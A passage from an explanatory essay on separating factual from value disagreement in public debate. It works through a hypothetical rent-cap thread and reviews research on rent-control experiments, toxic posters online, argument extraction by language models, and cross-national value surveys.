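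She can *vary the audience* by asking the question both in public and in secret. This identifies Dan, but it does not separate Ana from Cara.

She can also *stipulate the facts* by asking people what they would want if a shortage were coming. They don't have to believe the forecast, but their answers are only as accurate as their predictions of their own reactions. If people give numerical scores in private, two such questions are enough to recover the weights. Cara would score +10 for a stipulated chance of 0.2 and +4 for 0.8. The difference of 6 equals 10 × *F* × 0.6, so *F* = 1 and therefore *T* = 3. Eve would score +2 and −4, which gives her weights of 1 and 1. This only works if people use the scale in the same way. Someone with weights of 6 and 2 would always take Cara's side with twice the score, so the ratio of the weights is more reliable than either weight alone.

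In *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, Müller and Gsottbauer (2021) surveyed 4,034 people in Germany. They told one group that rent control in San Francisco had cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, a second that it had probably raised market rents in the long run, and a third that more than 80% of a panel of economists opposed it. A control group read about Brexit. Beforehand, people expected on average that rent control would cut supply by about 8.5%. The supply figure lowered forecasts of supply by about 3.5 percentage points relative to the control group. All three messages reduced support for rent control, and the one about economists had about twice the effect of the other two. Left-wing respondents started out more optimistic and revised their forecasts more, which narrowed the gap in support between left and right by about a quarter.

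The share of the gap that came from disagreement about facts, rather than values, could be larger or smaller than a quarter. It could be larger because the information moved people's beliefs only part of the way. If Ana moved from 0.2 to 0.3, her score would fall to +1 and she would still support the cap. Left and right may also have disagreed about facts that the survey did not mention. But the share could be smaller, because the message about economists may have worked partly through deference, without changing anyone's forecast of supply.

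Müller and Gsottbauer found that views on fairness and the prospect of personal gain were the main drivers of support. This suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even with better forecasts. But they measured people's views on fairness without varying them, and people may call a policy fair because they already support it. The scoring model also has no term for personal gain, which a fuller version would need.

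Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger (2025) ran a larger experiment with 18,000 people in Germany. Support for rent control fell when people were told about its harmful effects on prices and supply, and rose when they were told it can keep low-income tenants from losing their homes. The second message changes the 4 in the formula, not *p*, because how much a cap helps tenants is also a factual question. A researcher who stipulated only what would happen to supply might therefore mistake a belief about displacement for a value.

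### Where the model fails

The formula treats *p* and the weights as independent. If Cara's concern for tenants made her doubt forecasts of a shortage, *p* would partly reflect her values. An experiment that changed her forecast would then make the disagreement look purely factual.

Information also has an effect only if people believe it. Müller and Gsottbauer found consistently larger effects among respondents who trusted the information. Dolls and colleagues found that people's prior beliefs affected how credible and politically neutral the information seemed to them. If Ana hears 0.8 but moves her forecast only to 0.3, a researcher who assumes that she accepted the figure will calculate her weight on tenants as 2.25. The researcher can avoid this mistake by asking for her forecast again afterwards, as Müller and Gsottbauer did. Ana may still have had good reason to doubt the source. The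 change in her forecast may also fade. *Economists' Narratives, Economic Literacy, and Support for Rent Control*, a German experiment registered to start in August 2026, will measure support after people read economists' arguments and again in a follow-up survey.

The model also records which side a post takes but not how angry it is. *Dynamics of Polarization Under Normative Institutions and Opinion Expression Stewarding* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models a person's private opinion separately from how intensely they express it. People choose that intensity partly based on what they believe about their own side and the other. In that paper's model, media outlets and opinion leaders who want to push expressed opinion to one extreme do so by convincing people that their opponents are more extreme than they really are. The thread could therefore grow angrier because people misjudge the other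 side, even if nobody's weights or forecast changed.

Loyalty is harder to classify. The model treats approval as something Dan wants only when others are watching, but he might sincerely think that he ought to stand by his group. He would then support the cap even in a secret ballot, with a private score of +2. A researcher who left loyalty out of the formula would calculate his weight on tenants as 2.5. By the definition used here, Dan and Ben would have a value disagreement, though not one about tenants. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, so it does not settle how to count this disagreement. An eliciting AI could ask Dan privately whether he wants his loyalty to count, and whether he would still support the cap if his group changed its mind.

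## Platform data on who speaks online and what gets seen

The rent thread has four posters, but a real one might have thousands of readers who never write a word. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) analyzed a year of tweets, from June 2018 to June 2019, by a random sample of American adults with public accounts on Twitter, now called X. The median user never tweeted about national politics. Prolific political tweeters, who made up 6% of adults with public accounts, wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. Since 22% of Americans used Twitter at the time, this group was at most 1.3% of adults.

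This concentration extends beyond bad behaviour to ordinary political sharing. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. About 0.3% of them (2,107 people) shared 80% of the fake news, and 1.7% (11,199 people) shared 80% of the political news that was not fake.

### How many people Americans think are posting abuse

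*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 American adults. Respondents read about earlier research on Reddit and guessed what share of active accounts the researchers had found posting at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. The average guess was 43% according to the abstract and 41.5% in the analysis that pools the three studies, while the researchers had found 3.1%. Respondents also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the study they had read about found 8.5%.

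The Reddit figure comes from Deepak Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. They scored 1.8 billion comments with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, and counted an account if any of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. Lee and colleagues interpret that score as meaning that nine people in ten would find the comment severely toxic. They recalculated the share of accounts for lower cut-offs:

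| Score a comment must reach | Accounts with at least one such comment | Average guess minus this share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 38.4 points |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 27.6 points |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 20.9 points |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 12.1 points |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 8.4 points |

Respondents guessed too high at every cut-off, but the size of their error depends heavily on which one is right, and there are problems at both ends. Deepak Kumar and colleagues chose 0.9 to avoid false accusations, knowing that they would miss a lot. They had tested the tool on 16,000 comments that people had rated by hand. At 0.9, its precision *P* was 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the comments it flagged were toxic according to the raters. They also report an F1 score of 0.02. This score combines precision with recall *R*, the share of all toxic comments that the tool finds:

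*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Solving for *R* gives about 0.01, so the tool found only about 1% of the comments that raters had called at least moderately toxic. This figure is rough because the rated comments were not a simple random sample of Reddit.

Lower cut-offs produce false alarms. When Deepak Kumar's team checked comments that scored above 0.5 from accounts that had never scored above 0.9, only 19% were toxic. So very few accounts post abuse that the tool can reliably identify, but the share of people who are sometimes nasty could be several times higher than 3%.

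Lee and colleagues tested whether respondents had misunderstood the definition of "severely toxic". They asked 185 people to pick out the severely toxic comments from a set of 20. People did this very accurately but still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted such comments. All but eight guessed too high. This makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, although people who can recognise severe abuse might still have milder rudeness in mind when they guess how many people post severely toxic comments.

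Social media may not cause the error. Lee and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate small groups of all kinds, because they shift uncertain guesses towards the middle of the scale. Respondents who spent more time on Reddit were not significantly more or less accurate than the rest.

In the third study, 611 people read either a short history of Reddit or two paragraphs explaining how few users post harmful content. Those who read the explanation felt more positive, saw less moral decline in the United States, and were better at recognising that other Americans want less harmful content online. Lee and colleagues had also predicted that they would be less cynical about other people and more trusting, but they were neither.

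### Where the concentration figures come from

Lee and colleagues build on Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), who argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline, so people form a false picture of what others think. Most of the striking figures usually cited with this argument describe something narrower than they seem to.

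Deepak Kumar's team found that toxic accounts, which are 3% of Reddit accounts, produce 33% of the content. That 33% covers everything those accounts wrote, toxic or not. Their toxic comments made up 0.8% of Reddit. Lee's respondents guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of all content, which is close to the true 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may therefore have a fair idea of how much toxic content there is, but this does not follow, because only about one in forty of these accounts' comments was toxic.

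This study also cannot show that a small minority writes most of the toxic comments on Reddit. After identifying the 3.1% of accounts, Deepak Kumar's team looked for further toxic comments only among those accounts' comments. All 14 million toxic comments in the data therefore came from the 3.1%.

Within that group, most of the abuse that the team could detect came from people who were civil nearly all the time. The team sorted about half of the accounts into types. "Serial abusers", whose comments were toxic about 18% of the time, made up 4% of the accounts and wrote only 3% of the toxic comments. "Occasional abusers" wrote about 70%. A typical occasional abuser posted 521 comments, of which 2.4% were toxic.

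*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Srijan Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 1% of subreddits started 74% of the raids on other subreddits. This finding is the source of the well-known claim that 1% of communities cause 74% of online conflict. The study looked for posts that linked to a post in another subreddit and brought in an unusual number of commenters, then used a text classifier to pick out the links posted with hostile intent. This left 1,809 raids in 40 months. The figure excludes quarrels inside a subreddit, as the rent thread would be. Raids were also so rare that even if each had come from a different community, about 95% of the 36,000 communities would have started none.

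Srijan Kumar and colleagues also found that raiders and their targets tended to use similar words, which complicates the idea of fragmented discourse. Raiding communities and their targets averaged 0.51 on a measure of word similarity in their posts, against 0.34 for random pairs. One example is a pair of subreddits for and against the men's rights movement. These groups fight because they talk about the same thing. Once a raid began, though, people mostly replied to members of their own side.

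A third claim, that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online, appears in the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026). It comes from Pew's research on Twitter, which covers only one country before 2020. In the article's own, more recent case, researchers traced talk of mass deportations on X in the UK to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. That shows where the talk started, but people who joined in later may have sincerely supported mass deportations, and some may have held that view for years without posting about it.

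### Hostile people or a hostile medium

In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that people who were hostile online were just as hostile offline, and were mostly driven by a desire for status. Their eight studies, with 8,434 participants, found little support for the mismatch hypothesis, a common explanation for online hostility. It holds that the internet makes people behave worse because human psychology evolved for face-to-face conversation, and online they can't see whom they are talking to.

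Bor and Petersen suggest that online discussion feels worse partly because more people see each attack. A few people might hear an insult in a pub, but thousands of strangers may read one posted under a news story. Political Science Now's *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?* describes two of the tests. In one, participants rated identical political comments randomly labelled as made online or offline, to test whether people take more offence at the same words when they think they were written online. In another, participants reported how often they saw attacks on themselves, on friends and on strangers. If visibility explains why online discussion feels worse, the gap between online and offline reports should be largest for attacks on strangers, which people seldom witness in person. Bor and Petersen call their evidence for this explanation initial.

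*Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, by Bor, Marie and colleagues, found the same pattern outside the West in a larger survey of people's experience of political discussion. According to Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, the survey had 15,202 participants in 30 countries, and people who were hostile online were also hostile face to face in all 30.

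This correlation does not rule out an effect of the medium. If everyone were twice as rude online as offline, the rudest people offline would still be the rudest online, and the correlation would be perfect. Bor and Petersen's earlier finding that the same people are *equally* hostile in both settings is better evidence against such an effect, but it depends on people reporting their own behaviour accurately. The newer study used a dice game to look for dishonest answers and found no sign that people were hiding their hostility, though they may still misremember how they behaved.

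Platform records avoid that problem and give some support to both sides. Mamakos and Finkel analysed the comments of 6.3 million Reddit users. According to PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic*, people who took part in partisan subreddits were more toxic even when discussing something else, which suggests that the toxicity came from them and not from those subreddits. Deepak Kumar's team found that 88% of the abusive accounts that posted every week became neither more nor less toxic over time.

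But the same team found that the median abusive account commented in 27 subreddits and posted toxic comments in only 13% of them. Toxic comments also became more frequent across Reddit after the murder of George Floyd and around the attack on the US Capitol. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* cites earlier research suggesting that people who see toxic behaviour begin to behave that way themselves. People choose which subreddits they join, so none of these records can show whether someone is rude in a rude subreddit because the others are or joined it because he enjoys being rude.

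Both accounts give another reason not to infer people's values from their insults. Someone who insults Ben over the rent cap may want status or may be copying the last three commenters.

### What ranking adds and what happens when a feed changes

Most platforms predict which posts a user will react to and put those near the top. The Conversation's *Is social media fuelling political polarisation?* argues that this favours moralistic and hostile posts, which attract attention, while more moderate users avoid arguments that expose them to abuse. Hostile views then look more common than they are, because hostile people write more of the posts and platforms show those posts to more people.

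The effect may be smaller than this suggests. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed behavioural research and concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that algorithms are not mainly responsible for it. Ranking can favour hostile posts even if they remain a small share of the feed. For example, if 5 posts in 100 are hostile and a platform makes each of them twice as likely to appear, they become about 10% of what people see.

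Meta's own estimates are lower still. Deepak Kumar and colleagues cite the company's estimates that toxic posts made up about 0.15% of views on Facebook in 2021. At that rate, someone who looked at 200 posts a day would see a toxic one roughly every three days. Meta decides what it counts as toxic, so milder hostility is probably more common. But even rare abuse can reach many people. On Reddit, where 0.8% of comments were toxic, 55% of accounts had commented in a thread that contained a toxic comment.

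Lee's respondents said they wanted harmful material to spread less, and they underestimated how many other Americans agreed with them. This is a small case of hidden agreement, in which people who dislike the tone of public debate think others enjoy it. But agreeing that a discussion should be less abusive is much easier than agreeing on what a city should do about rents.

A recent field experiment shows how hard it is to infer from such wishes what will be good for people. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) asked 664 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33, a much lower threshold than in the Reddit study. For some of the others, it hid a similar number of posts at random, so that the researchers could separate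 the effect of removing toxicity from that of removing content. It left everyone else's feed unchanged.

After six weeks, the people with the cleaner feeds had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Of the possible causes that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues examined, loneliness changed the most, rising by 0.34 standard deviations. They think people often learn from toxic posts what their friends and allies are arguing about, so hiding those posts cuts people off.

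Two details support this interpretation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. And when the extension hid a toxic political post whose side was clear, the post usually came from the user's own side. Much of the hostility in a feed may therefore be unpleasant to read but show users that others share their side. This fits Hannon's comparison of partisans with sports fans, though the experiment did not test whether anyone believed what the posts claimed.

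Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found no evidence that the cleaner feed gave people more benign beliefs about others, though a few hundred participants may be too few to detect a small change. Lee's respondents saw less moral decline after reading two paragraphs on how few users post abuse, so telling people this may correct their picture of the public better than hiding the abuse.

### What silent people might think

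Even if a few loud people cause most of the conflict, everyone else may still disagree with one another. On a platform with Pew's proportions, the 60 most active of 1,000 users would write 730 of 1,000 posts about the rent cap. If all 60 support the cap and the other 940 users are evenly divided, as are their posts, 87% of posts support the cap but only 53% of users do. If the other 940 all oppose it, 73% of posts still support the cap, but only 6% of users do. The feed looks one-sided in both cases, although the other 940 are evenly split in the first and unanimous in the second.

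A small group of posters could also represent the public, as a small random sample does, if they were similar to people who don't post. According to Pew Research Center, people who tweet about national politics are colder towards the other party than people who don't. This difference in affective polarization need not match any difference in their views on rents, abortion or war.

People also stay silent for different reasons. One reader of the rent thread has no opinion, another agrees with Ana and sees no point in repeating her, and a third agrees with Cara but fears the replies. Kuran's account of preference falsification suggests that the third reader's view could be widespread without appearing in any platform record. Platforms can log how long each reader looked at the thread, but not why each one stayed silent.

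If an AI used people's posts to learn what they want, it would count some people hundreds of times and most people not at all. Interviewing each person once, as Anthropic's interviewer did, keeps frequent posters from counting more than others, but people who volunteer may also be unusual. Finding out what silent readers want requires asking a random sample of them.

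## Text analysis of what opposing arguments rest on

Platform records show who posts about rents and how widely a post spreads. The posts also contain reasons, and language models can now collect and compare the reasons in thousands of arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does this for the debate over the risks of AI. It uses nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose interviews typically last two to three hours and often concern AI.

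Their method has six steps:

1. *Summarise.* Language models condense what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out the host.
2. *Extract.* The models list each conclusion the guest reached, the premises that support it, and how those premises fit together.
3. *Label.* They label each premise as one of five types, described below.
4. *Fill gaps.* They assume the guest meant to make a coherent argument, add any premise it needs, and mark that premise as implicit.
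5. *Pair.* They sort conclusions by topic and attitude, then pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. If one person could hold both conclusions, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
6. *Find the root.* In the remaining pairs, they look for premises that contradict each other. A contradiction is a *root* if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences.

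In the rent thread, the five types might look like this:

- *Definition:* "A cap is a legal limit on yearly increases."
- *Current fact:* "Half the homes in this city are rented."
- *Forecast:* "Rents will keep rising."
- *Cause:* "A cap drives builders away."
- *Evaluation:* "Sitting tenants should come first."

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source and makes the final decision.

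### What the three debates rest on

The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, usually with four to seven premises each. Koçak and colleagues then compared three debates: whether AI might cause human extinction, what it will do to jobs, and what it will do to human relationships.

| | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 209 | 120 | 98 |
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
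| Pairs that truly conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots about evaluations | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Roots about definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Only about a quarter of the paired opposing arguments about relationships contradict each other. One guest may say that AI companions ease loneliness and another that companies could use them to manipulate people, but a person could believe both. Anyone who sorted the guests into two camps would greatly overestimate how much they disagree.

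Beliefs about the world (causes, forecasts and current facts) make up 85% of the roots in the debate on extinction, 93% in the debate on jobs and 60% in the debate on relationships. The other 40% in the relationships debate are evaluations and definitions. Some of those definitions probably express values too, because whether a chatbot can be a real friend depends partly on what one wants from a friend.

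This contrast is weaker than it looks. Causes are still the largest category in the debate on relationships, and people in that debate talk about values more to begin with. Evaluations make up about 26% of their premises, compared with 17% in the debate on extinction. Koçak and colleagues found that clashes over evaluations and definitions were somewhat more common than the amount of such talk would predict, but neither difference was statistically significant. The relationships debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

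### Sam Altman and Ray Dalio on jobs

Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dalio, an investor, appeared on the podcast more than 300 episodes apart. Both expected automation to eliminate jobs. Altman concluded that society would end up richer and that the change was no cause for concern. Dalio concluded that it was an emergency that required a serious plan. The models found four root conflicts:

- *Cause:* whether the gains will be widely shared or will widen the gap between rich and poor.
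- *Cause:* whether job losses will correct themselves or persist unless governments act.
- *Evaluation:* whether the change is desirable or a serious harm to social stability.
- *Evaluation:* whether a change that is good on average but harms many people calls for urgent action.

Altman's and Dalio's premises suggest that the two may share values, although Koçak and colleagues present them as a rare pair who disagree as much about values as about how the world works. Altman considers it desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones, and Dalio considers polarization and inequality serious harms. Most people would accept both judgments. If Altman came to expect the inequality that Dalio predicts, he might also call it a serious harm, and they would no longer disagree about causes or about whether the change is desirable.

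Dalio also did not state either of his evaluations or his premise that the harm will persist unless governments act. The models supplied these, so three of the four roots depend on something he did not say. The best candidate for a value disagreement is whether harm to many people can make a change an emergency even if it is good on average. To find out whether they disagree about this, someone would have to ask Altman whether he would still be unconcerned if most people gained and millions lost their livelihoods.

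A pair of arguments from the debate on relationships looks more like a clash of values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he values and prefers real human interaction. Koçak and colleagues note that he does not contest her figures, so better data on loneliness might not change his mind. But Huberman was talking about AI personas on dating apps, and the argument the models extracted from him doesn't mention loneliness, so he may never have considered her figures.

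### Values that speakers leave unstated

Someone who analyses text may mistake silence about values for agreement. Koçak and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it matters because speakers in their data left 42.5% of evaluative premises implicit, compared with 32.3% of causal premises, about 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts.

Their first defence is that the models add these missing premises, so an unstated value can still show up as a conflict. This helps, but the models add only what an argument needs to make sense, and a very mild value is often enough. Suppose Cara posts, "Keep the cap, tenants need protection." A model might add the premise that tenants' welfare matters. Ben agrees with that premise, but disagrees with Cara because she gives tenants three times as much weight as future renters. Her post makes sense without that weighting, so the model wouldn't add it.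 The method also excludes differences of emphasis, which account for many value disagreements, so it probably undercounts value disagreements.

AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues compare the two and say that this is not a clash of values because both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Both almost certainly do, but the extracted arguments contain no evaluations, stated or implicit. The method therefore could not have detected a disagreement between them about how much risk the benefits of AI would justify.

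The 42.5% is also a share of only the evaluations that the models found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, not with the interviews. They also did not check the later steps that identify conflicts, where DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict between premises only about 70% to 74% of the time.

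The second defence is stronger. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months. They could ask one another about unstated values, and their disagreements were also about causes and forecasts rather than morality. Yet their views moved only a little closer. An AI could therefore correctly classify a disagreement as factual and still be unable to resolve it, because nobody can check in advance whether, for example, superintelligence will arrive gradually.

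People can disagree in ordinary conversation without noticing, which is another reason not to treat silence as agreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studied such disagreements, including 116 from real meetings that the participants confirmed. Only 18.1% were about definitions. Most of the others concerned criteria, scope, presuppositions or procedure, so agreeing on what words mean would not have exposed them. GPT-5.4 detected hidden disagreements with an F1 score of only 49.5%, even when the researchers probed for them directly with multiple-choice questions. A model that performs this poorly will also miss some of the values that podcast guests leave unstated.

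### Estimating values from Reddit comments

Podcast guests have hours to explain themselves, but most people online write a sentence or two. Researchers can get around this by combining many comments by the same person. *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (Van der Meer, 2025) describes a study that Van der Meer and three colleagues first published in 2023. It tested whether Reddit users with different values disagree more.

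The researchers collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users. They trained a language model to recognise when a comment was relevant to any of ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Each user's *value profile* recorded how often each value came up. The researchers then took pairs of users whose exchanges other people had labelled as agreement or disagreement, and tested whether those who disagreed had less similar profiles.

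The researchers ran 100 versions of this test, using five subreddits, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions. For each version they calculated a *Bayes factor*. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if there is a link as if there is none. They counted anything above 3 as evidence of a link and anything below one third as evidence against it. Most tests favoured no link. Six favoured a link, five of them in a subreddit about Black Lives Matter. When the researchers replaced one profile in each pair with 26 people's answers to a questionnaire about their values, most results were inconclusive.

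This does not show that values are irrelevant to online disagreement. The model recorded whether a comment was relevant to a value but not whether the writer was for or against it, so someone who constantly attacked tradition could get the same profile as someone who defended it just as often. Van der Meer also found that some pairs were disagreeing about specific content or answering factual questions, where a general profile would help little. Ana and Ben, who have identical values and opposite positions on the cap, would count as evidence against a link between values and disagreement.

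Readers often disagree about which values a post expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's values. For example, everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement was low overall, and a standard language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another.

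Epstein and colleagues then trained a model to adapt to each reader using a few of that person's ratings. Its predictions matched the reader's judgments better than other people's ratings did. The model could help a platform choose what to show someone, but it predicts the values a reader sees in a post, which may not be the writer's values. If Ben and Cara each had such a model, the two models might predict different values for the same post by Ana.

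Even agreement can be hard to recognise. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies in a subreddit about Brexit. Human annotators had labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral, but were unanimous on only 5,555 of 15,745. Among the replies with unanimous labels, users divided more neatly into two camps in months with more language that strengthens or exaggerates claims. But the language in one month did little to predict the division in the next. Guo and colleagues caution that people who disagree with a statement do not necessarily have an opposing political identity.

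### Where people show their ideology

*When, Where, and With Whom We Polarize* measured how strongly comments signal ideology, using hundreds of millions of comments and likes on public Facebook pages from January 2015 to February 2017, around the 2016 US election. The researchers trained language models to estimate a commenter's ideology and calibrated the estimates with human ratings, so the measure reflects what readers would perceive.

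Researchers found ideological signals throughout public discussion, even when the topic was not political. The signals grew stronger before the election, weakened afterwards, and returned around major political events. People also signalled more when replying to a strongly ideological message from either side. An insult from an opponent or a rallying cry from an ally can therefore make a thread look more divided.

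People's basic values probably did not shift with the election calendar, so these changes are a reason not to treat a strongly ideological comment as a direct record of its writer's values. Elections may also have brought in different commenters or topics. The measure is broader than identity signalling because it includes cues that people give off without meaning to. Ana might sound left-wing because she says "tenants' rights", while Dan might use the same phrase to please his group.

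People's moral language also varies with who is around them. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* found that right-wing Reddit users linked partisanship with morality more strongly among their own side than in mixed subreddits, while left-wing users did so equally in both. The right-wing users may have been censoring themselves in mixed company, though the study could not establish the cause. An AI that read only the mixed subreddits would conclude that right-wing users moralised politics less than left-wing users, and would miss how they talked among themselves.

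Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. They assume that speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are honest. If Dan copied Ana's argument word for word, the models would extract the same premises from both posts and label them as the same beliefs about supply. The premises would still be useful, because an eliciting AI could privately ask each of them about those premises.

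## Surveys of what people value and what they think others value

In a survey, researchers can ask the same questions of people who post and people who never do. If they surveyed the city in the rent thread, they could measure how much people differ in their values, as Ben and Cara do; how much they differ in their positions on the cap, as Ana and Ben do; and how much people's views differ from what others think they are. For example, Ben might think Ana wants to punish landlords, when she only wants homes that people can afford.

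### How far apart countries are

The World Values Survey has collected answers from dozens of countries since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to test whether values have converged as the world has become more connected. They took 40 questions that appeared in every wave, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the spread of the countries' averages. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

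Differences between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The standard deviation of the countries' averages, a measure of spread, rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. When Australians first took part, 39% of them chose obedience, compared with 32% of Pakistanis. In the latest data, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis chose it.

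This divergence has slowed. In the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further from the world median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Most of the change came before social media was widespread, so online argument is unlikely to be the main cause. Neighbouring countries became more similar in their values even as values diverged worldwide.

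Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries. It rose in some and fell in others. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another, such as Norway and Sweden, also tend to have values further from those of the rest of the world. An AI might therefore find a common will more easily in Norway than in India, but what it found in Norway would be a poor guide to what people want elsewhere.

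Some of these "values" depend partly on factual beliefs. A person may call divorce unjustifiable only because she believes it harms children, and the survey does not measure that belief.

### Why different averages can go with a large overlap

Researchers often describe the gap between two groups by a number called *d*, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the two curves overlap by

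*overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The last two columns of this table follow from the same assumptions.

| *d* | Overlap | Share of the higher group above the lower group's average | Higher group's share at the far end, as a multiple of the lower group's |
|---|---|---|---|
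| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 5.1 |
| 1.6 | 42% | 95% | 15 |

Two groups with a medium difference in their average views overlap by 80%, but the group with the higher average has nearly three times as large a share of people with very strong views. "Very strong" here means more than two standard deviations above the lower group's average. If those people write most of the posts, the groups will look much further apart online than they are.

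Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, applied this measure to data from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared groups by gender, age, education, income, country and religion on 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was above 90%. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did (*d* = 0.51), but the two groups' answers overlapped by 80%. India and Libya differed most in trust in science, with an overlap of only 42%, although people in both countries trusted science on average.

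Hanel and colleagues also found that readers greatly underestimate how similar two groups are when a bar chart's vertical axis shows only part of the scale. Psychologists publish a lot of charts like this. In an example from the University of Essex's *Background information*, average scores make British Conservative and Labour voters look quite different in how much they value being helpful, but the full set of answers shows a lot of overlap.

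There are two reasons to be careful with these high percentages. Careless or random answers widen both curves and so increase the overlap. Small differences also add up across values. If two groups differed by a *d* of 0.5 on each of ten unrelated values, they would overlap by 80% on any one value but only about 43% on all ten together.

Two groups can overlap completely in their values even when the people within each group disagree. Suppose that in each of two parties, half the members hold one view about tenants and half hold the opposite view. The parties would then overlap by 100% on this question. A high overlap means that you can infer little about someone's values from her group. This is evidence against the idea that the groups form two moral camps, but it isn't evidence that people want the same things.

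### Ratings hide rankings

People on the left and right also look similar when they rate their own values. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants all gave their highest ratings to independence of thought and action and to caring for people close to them, and their lowest to power. Some differences appear among lower-ranked values. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, which used ratings from about 9,000 people, libertarians rated conformity, security and tradition as much less important than conservatives did, and resembled liberals on most values.

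Few people will tell a researcher that kindness or freedom is unimportant, so ratings of abstract values tend to show agreement. But *The grand old party* notes that Schwartz, whose list of basic values many of these studies use, defined values as ordered by relative importance. Two people could both give the highest rating to "security for tenants" and "room for newcomers", and a researcher would record no difference between them unless she also asked which should come first.

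More specific questions show larger gaps. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* (Garcia-Rada and Norton, 2020) used a 2013 survey in which people in 39 countries said whether eight kinds of behaviour were morally acceptable. Democrats' and Republicans' answers overlapped by 81% on average, with 93% overlap on contraception, 75% on homosexuality and 66% on abortion. An overlap of 66% means that about a third of one party would have to change their answers for the two parties to match.

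Garcia-Rada and Norton then calculated the same overlap for every pair of countries. On average, the two American parties overlapped more than 70% of the country pairs did, though on abortion that share was only 42%. An AI that serves the whole world would thus meet larger differences in moral opinion than one that serves Americans of both parties. But the data are old, and Americans' positions moved further apart for several years afterwards.

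### Whether Americans have moved apart or only sorted

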